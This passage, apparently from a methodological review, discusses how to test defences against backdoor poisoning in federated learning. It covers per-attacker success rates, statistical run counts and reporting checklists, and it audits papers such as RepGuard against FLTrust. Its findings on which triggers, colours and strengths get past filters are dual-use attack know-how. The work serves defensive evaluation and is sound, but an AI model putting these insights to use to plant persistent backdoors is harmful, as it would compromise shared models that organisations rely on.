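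The value of an adaptive test depends on how strong its attack is. Fenaux and colleagues compare testing against an all-knowing attacker to the way cryptographers design ciphers, because a defence that withstands such an attacker should withstand any attacker who knows less. That would let a tester skip many cells with less-informed attackers, but only if the attack makes the best possible use of what the attacker knows, which is hard to prove. The attacker's assumed knowledge should also match the cell being tested. Colluders can plan their updates together, whereas an independent attacker may know the defence in detail but not know that there are other attackers.

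### What to measure

Each backdoor needs its own ASR. For $k$ backdoors with rates $\text{ASR}_1$ to $\text{ASR}_k$, the worst ASR and the share above a threshold $\tau$ are

$$\text{worst} = \max_j \text{ASR}_j, \qquad \text{share}_\tau = \frac{\#\{j : \text{ASR}_j \ge \tau\}}{k}$$

The tester should set the threshold before seeing any results. Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning passes at the 50% threshold that Fenaux and colleagues used but fails at the 20% threshold that Ye and colleagues used.

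The tester should report clean accuracy beside every ASR, preferably with a figure for each class. For a filter, the tester should also record the share of malicious updates it admits and the share of honest ones it rejects. These shares help explain a result but can't replace the ASR. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with the complete trigger, FLTrust admitted 64% of the malicious updates and FLAME only 22%, yet the ASR was lower with FLTrust. FLTrust may give an update very little weight even after admitting it.

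The last measure is the ASR after the attackers leave. Lian and colleagues call success during the attack "exposure" and use "persistence" only for what remains after a period of honest training. Persistence may need to be measured more than once. When Nguyen and colleagues had one attacker submit a single scaled-up update on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell at first, began to rise after 20 honest rounds, and reached nearly 70% by round 100. A tester who stopped at round 20 would have missed the recovery. On three other datasets, the ASR kept falling towards zero. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the dataset but don't explain it.

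### Why averages mislead

These made-up results show how much an average can hide.

| Test | ASR of each backdoor | Average | Worst | Share above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2%, 3%, 1%, 4%, 95% | 21% | 95% | 1 of 5 |
| Defence B | 19%, 23%, 20%, 22%, 21% | 21% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Defence A with five more attackers | As above, and five at 1% | 11% | 95% | 1 of 10 |

Defence A leaves one attacker with a backdoor that almost always works, while defence B leaves no attacker with a reliable one. The third row adds five incompetent attackers, which nearly halves A's average even though the working backdoor is as dangerous as before.

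In real results too, an average ASR can hide large differences between backdoors. Alex and colleagues reported a low average for BaDLoss on CIFAR-10, but one trigger had an ASR of 34%. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with eight attackers taking turns, the final average on Fashion-MNIST was 27.8%, with individual backdoors between 1.9% and 73.9%.

On Tiny-ImageNet, where that test broke the model, the average ASR was 12.4%, because the last backdoor had an ASR of 99.3% and the other seven had 0%. The worst ASR is also misleading here, because the model was probably predicting the last attacker's target whether or not the trigger was present. Its clean accuracy was 0.5%, which is what a model would score on 200 equally common classes if it gave every image the same label. An operator would notice that immediately, so it hardly counts as a hidden backdoor.

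Averaging over repeated runs can hide a working backdoor even when the tester reports each attacker separately. This can happen when three attackers exclude one another, as in Li and colleagues' study of infighting, and a different one wins in each run.

| Run | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Worst in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| 2 | 3% | 95% | 2% | 95% |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 97% |
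| Average | 33% | 33% | 33% | 96% |

No attacker's attack success rate (ASR) averages more than about a third across runs, but every model has a working backdoor. The tester should therefore take the highest ASR in each run before averaging across runs.

### How many runs

Training involves chance, so a tester should compare two conditions in pairs of runs with the same random seed, keeping the clients, their data and the sampling order the same within each pair. The sign test then asks how often luck alone would make one condition win so consistently. If neither is really better, each pair is a coin toss, and the probability that all $n$ pairs agree, in either direction, is

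$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Five agreeing pairs, the number Lian and colleagues had, give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. Six is therefore the smallest number of pairs that can pass this test at the usual threshold of 0.05, and only if all six agree. If one of the six goes the other way, the p-value is 0.22.

A test matrix needs more than six agreeing pairs per comparison, because it makes many comparisons. If a tester runs eight independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance that at least one shows six agreeing pairs is about 22%. Keeping the overall risk of a false positive under 5% takes nine agreeing pairs per comparison. Few testers can run every cell nine times, so a reasonable compromise is to choose one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

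The sign test also ignores how large the differences are, so a report should always show the individual results beside it. Lian and colleagues warn that a split trigger often either succeeds or fails completely, in which case the mean describes neither outcome. They also note that one attack's reported ASR of 86.7% after 100 honest rounds was the best of three runs.

### A reporting checklist

Lian and colleagues used their results to draw up a minimum checklist for tests of attacks by several clients. It deals mainly with attackers who cooperate, so the last column adds what a reader would need to know about independent attackers, based on how they have affected one another in experiments.

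| What to report | Why | What to add for independent attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The number of attackers, and how many took part in each round | To separate the attackers' resources from their organisation | How often each took part, and how often two or more met in one round |
| The budget, and which parts of it the comparison holds equal | To make split and complete triggers comparable | Each attacker's own budget, and whether a newcomer reduces the others' |
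| A baseline in which the same attackers use the complete trigger in the same layout | To isolate the effect of splitting | Each attacker alone, with the budget it has in the group |
| The position of the pieces, and how long the attackers train locally | Because either can change the result | How similar the triggers are, and the target of each |
| The ASR of single pieces and combinations of pieces | To find out what the model learned | The ASR of every trigger, for its own target and for the others' |
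| The ASR after a period of honest training | To separate persistence from exposure | The ASR after each attacker leaves, while the others continue |
| Clean accuracy beside every ASR | To rule out a broken model | How often images with a trigger still get the correct label |
| Malicious updates admitted | To show what got past the defence | A separate figure for each attacker |
| The ASR of single pieces under the defence | To check that no piece still works | The ASR of every trigger after any filtering or repair |

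Checking each trigger against the other attackers' targets matters because similar triggers can set off one another's backdoors. Suppose one attacker's sticker is meant to make the model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and another attacker's similar sticker is meant to make the model read it as a warning sign. If the first sticker produces "warning" 90% of the time, its attack success rate (ASR) is at most 10%, but a car would still drive past the stop sign.

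Lian and colleagues also recommend comparing any group of attackers with the strongest known attacks by a single client.

### How researchers usually test

*The Last Line of Defense* shows how far common practice is from such a checklist. Abad, Krček and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), although their introduction describes such tests as almost non-existent. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run. The newest of the five most common attacks in the tests dated from 2021.

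The survey also found that defence tests relied heavily on small images. It reports in one place that 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and in another that 73% were tested only on those datasets. About 20% used ImageNet-1k. The survey recorded details such as the poisoning rate and type of attack from each paper, but not the number of attackers, so it doesn't show how rare tests with several attackers are.

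Abad, Krček and colleagues then ran 15 defences against five attacks, one at a time, using each defence's default settings. The defence PDB had a clean accuracy of about 99% and an ASR below 10% on MNIST but failed completely on ImageNet-1k. Only Metasift, which screens training data, did well on ImageNet-1k, with an ASR of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced clean accuracy to 12.6% even when nobody had poisoned the data. Abad, Krček and colleagues acknowledge that better settings would probably have made some of these defences work, but a buyer who doesn't know which attack to expect has no obvious way to choose those settings.

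They also repeated one attack ten times against each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them, so a single run per cell would be close to useless for those.

Tests of federated defences have similar problems. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers and found that about 30% used only MNIST, which is hard to poison, and 40% used only simple attacks such as swapping labels. Its own tests of three defences used untargeted attacks with 20% of clients malicious, so they show that weak tests can make a defence look stronger than it is, but not how large this effect is for backdoors.

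The colour of a trigger can change the result. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) trained a model to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs. Two of the ten clients colluded, using an image editor to add masks or sunglasses to people's faces. The table shows the average ASR when only the accessory's colour differed.

| Trigger and target | No defence: black | No defence: white | Multi-Krum: black | Multi-Krum: white |
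|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair to "blond" | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Sunglasses, black hair to "blond" | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Mask, blond hair to "black" | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses, blond hair to "black" | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

The colour closer to the target worked better in all eight comparisons. The largest gap, 14 points, is the least certain because the black mask's ASR had a standard deviation of 35 points in that comparison and clean accuracy was also unstable. The table also can't show how much Multi-Krum helped, because the attackers switched to a stronger method in the runs with Multi-Krum.

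In a test with independent attackers, a trigger may outperform the others because its colour suits its target, not because of the rival attacks or the defence. Running each attacker alone first would reveal the difference. Swapping the triggers between attackers would be better still, if there is time.

### Hints that a real defender would not have

Some tests accidentally leak information to the defence. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, looked for such leaks in federated intrusion detection, where organisations jointly train a model to recognise attacks in network traffic. They studied defences that compare each client with a small trusted dataset, as FLTrust does. Earlier tests, including an earlier version of their own, had rescaled the traffic measurements using averages that included the test data and drawn the trusted dataset from the clients' data. Some had also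 given the defence the attacker's exact trigger.

Knowing the trigger made more difference than any other factor the paper measured separately. With RepGuard, the paper's own defence, the attack success rate was 49% when the defender didn't know the trigger and 12% when it did. A server that knew the trigger could look for it directly, so only the 49% is relevant to a real defender.

They also varied the trigger's strength, which is the amount the attacker adds to some of the traffic measurements. At a strength of 0.5, the ASR was 40% with no defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At 2 and above, it was close to 100% in all three cases. A paper that tested only a strength of 0.5 could truthfully report that RepGuard cut the ASR by three quarters.

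Extra runs also changed some conclusions. On one dataset, a variant of RepGuard appeared after three runs to leave a much lower ASR than FLTrust. After six runs, the ASR was 40% for the variant and 59% for FLTrust, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.20).

### Auditing one claim

Tusar and Sazid claim that RepGuard gives a substantially lower attack success rate (ASR) than FLTrust when client data is very uneven or there are many attackers. They are careful not to claim that it stops backdoors entirely, which makes their claim fair to audit.

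In each round, the server trains a reference model on its trusted data and gives client $i$ the score

$$s_i = w_r \cos(\bar\phi_i, \bar\phi_0) + w_\ell\, \text{sim}(z_i, z_0) + w_a\, \text{acc}_i$$

The first term compares the internal features of the client's model with those of the reference model, the second compares the two models' outputs, and the third is the client's accuracy on the trusted data. The weights add up to 1. With $N$ clients and an expected $f$ attackers, the server keeps the $N - 2f$ clients with the highest scores and mixes their updates with its own. The table shows the average ASR over six runs with ten clients.

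| Malicious clients | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| FLTrust | 67% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| RepGuard | 49% | 68% | 75% | 64% |

RepGuard has the lowest ASR in every column, but a backdoor that works half to three quarters of the time is still useful to an attacker. The improvement from three attackers to four may come from the selection rule. If the server raised $f$ along with the number of attackers, it kept four clients when there were three attackers and only two when there were four, so it relied more on its own data. Under the same rule, it would keep no clients with five attackers.

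The statistical evidence is weaker than "substantially" implies. The comparison with FLTrust gave a p-value of 0.036 with four attackers and about 0.07 with two or three. With four columns to compare, a cautious reader would want a p-value below 0.0125. For very uneven data, the ASR was 48% with RepGuard and 86% with FLTrust, and one standard test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.008 while another gave 0.06. An exact version of the second test gives 0.06 when one of the six pairs, the one with the smallest difference, favours FLTrust.

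| Choice | Cells filled | Cells left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | One to four | Eight, which would need at least 17 clients under RepGuard's rule |
| Coordination | Clients that apparently all repeat one attack | Independent attackers |
| Targets | Same: every trigger leads to "benign" | Different |
| Budget | Additive | Fixed |
| Timing | Joint | Sequential |
| Attack | Fixed, for one to four attackers | Adaptive, for most numbers of attackers |

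Tusar and Sazid tested an adaptive attacker, which trained its model to process clean data much as the shared model did. This didn't raise the ASR, which was 39%, compared with 40% for the ordinary attack. They don't state how many clients were malicious in that test. There may have been only one, because the ordinary attack reached 84% without a defence, the same as with one malicious client in the table. They also concede that newer attacks are stronger.

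The results also lack figures for malicious updates admitted and for the ASR after the attackers leave, and runs with this strength of trigger apparently lasted only three rounds. The malicious clients also reverse the direction of their updates to damage the model, so RepGuard may be catching some of them because of that cruder attack, and a client that only planted a backdoor might score higher.

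Differences between attackers' targets matter less in intrusion detection than in most applications, because nearly every attacker wants the detector to label their traffic "benign". Independent attackers would therefore share a target, and their backdoors might strengthen one another. The first untested combination to try is four independent attackers who alter different traffic measurements, all target "benign" and don't reverse their updates, with ASR measured separately for each trigger.
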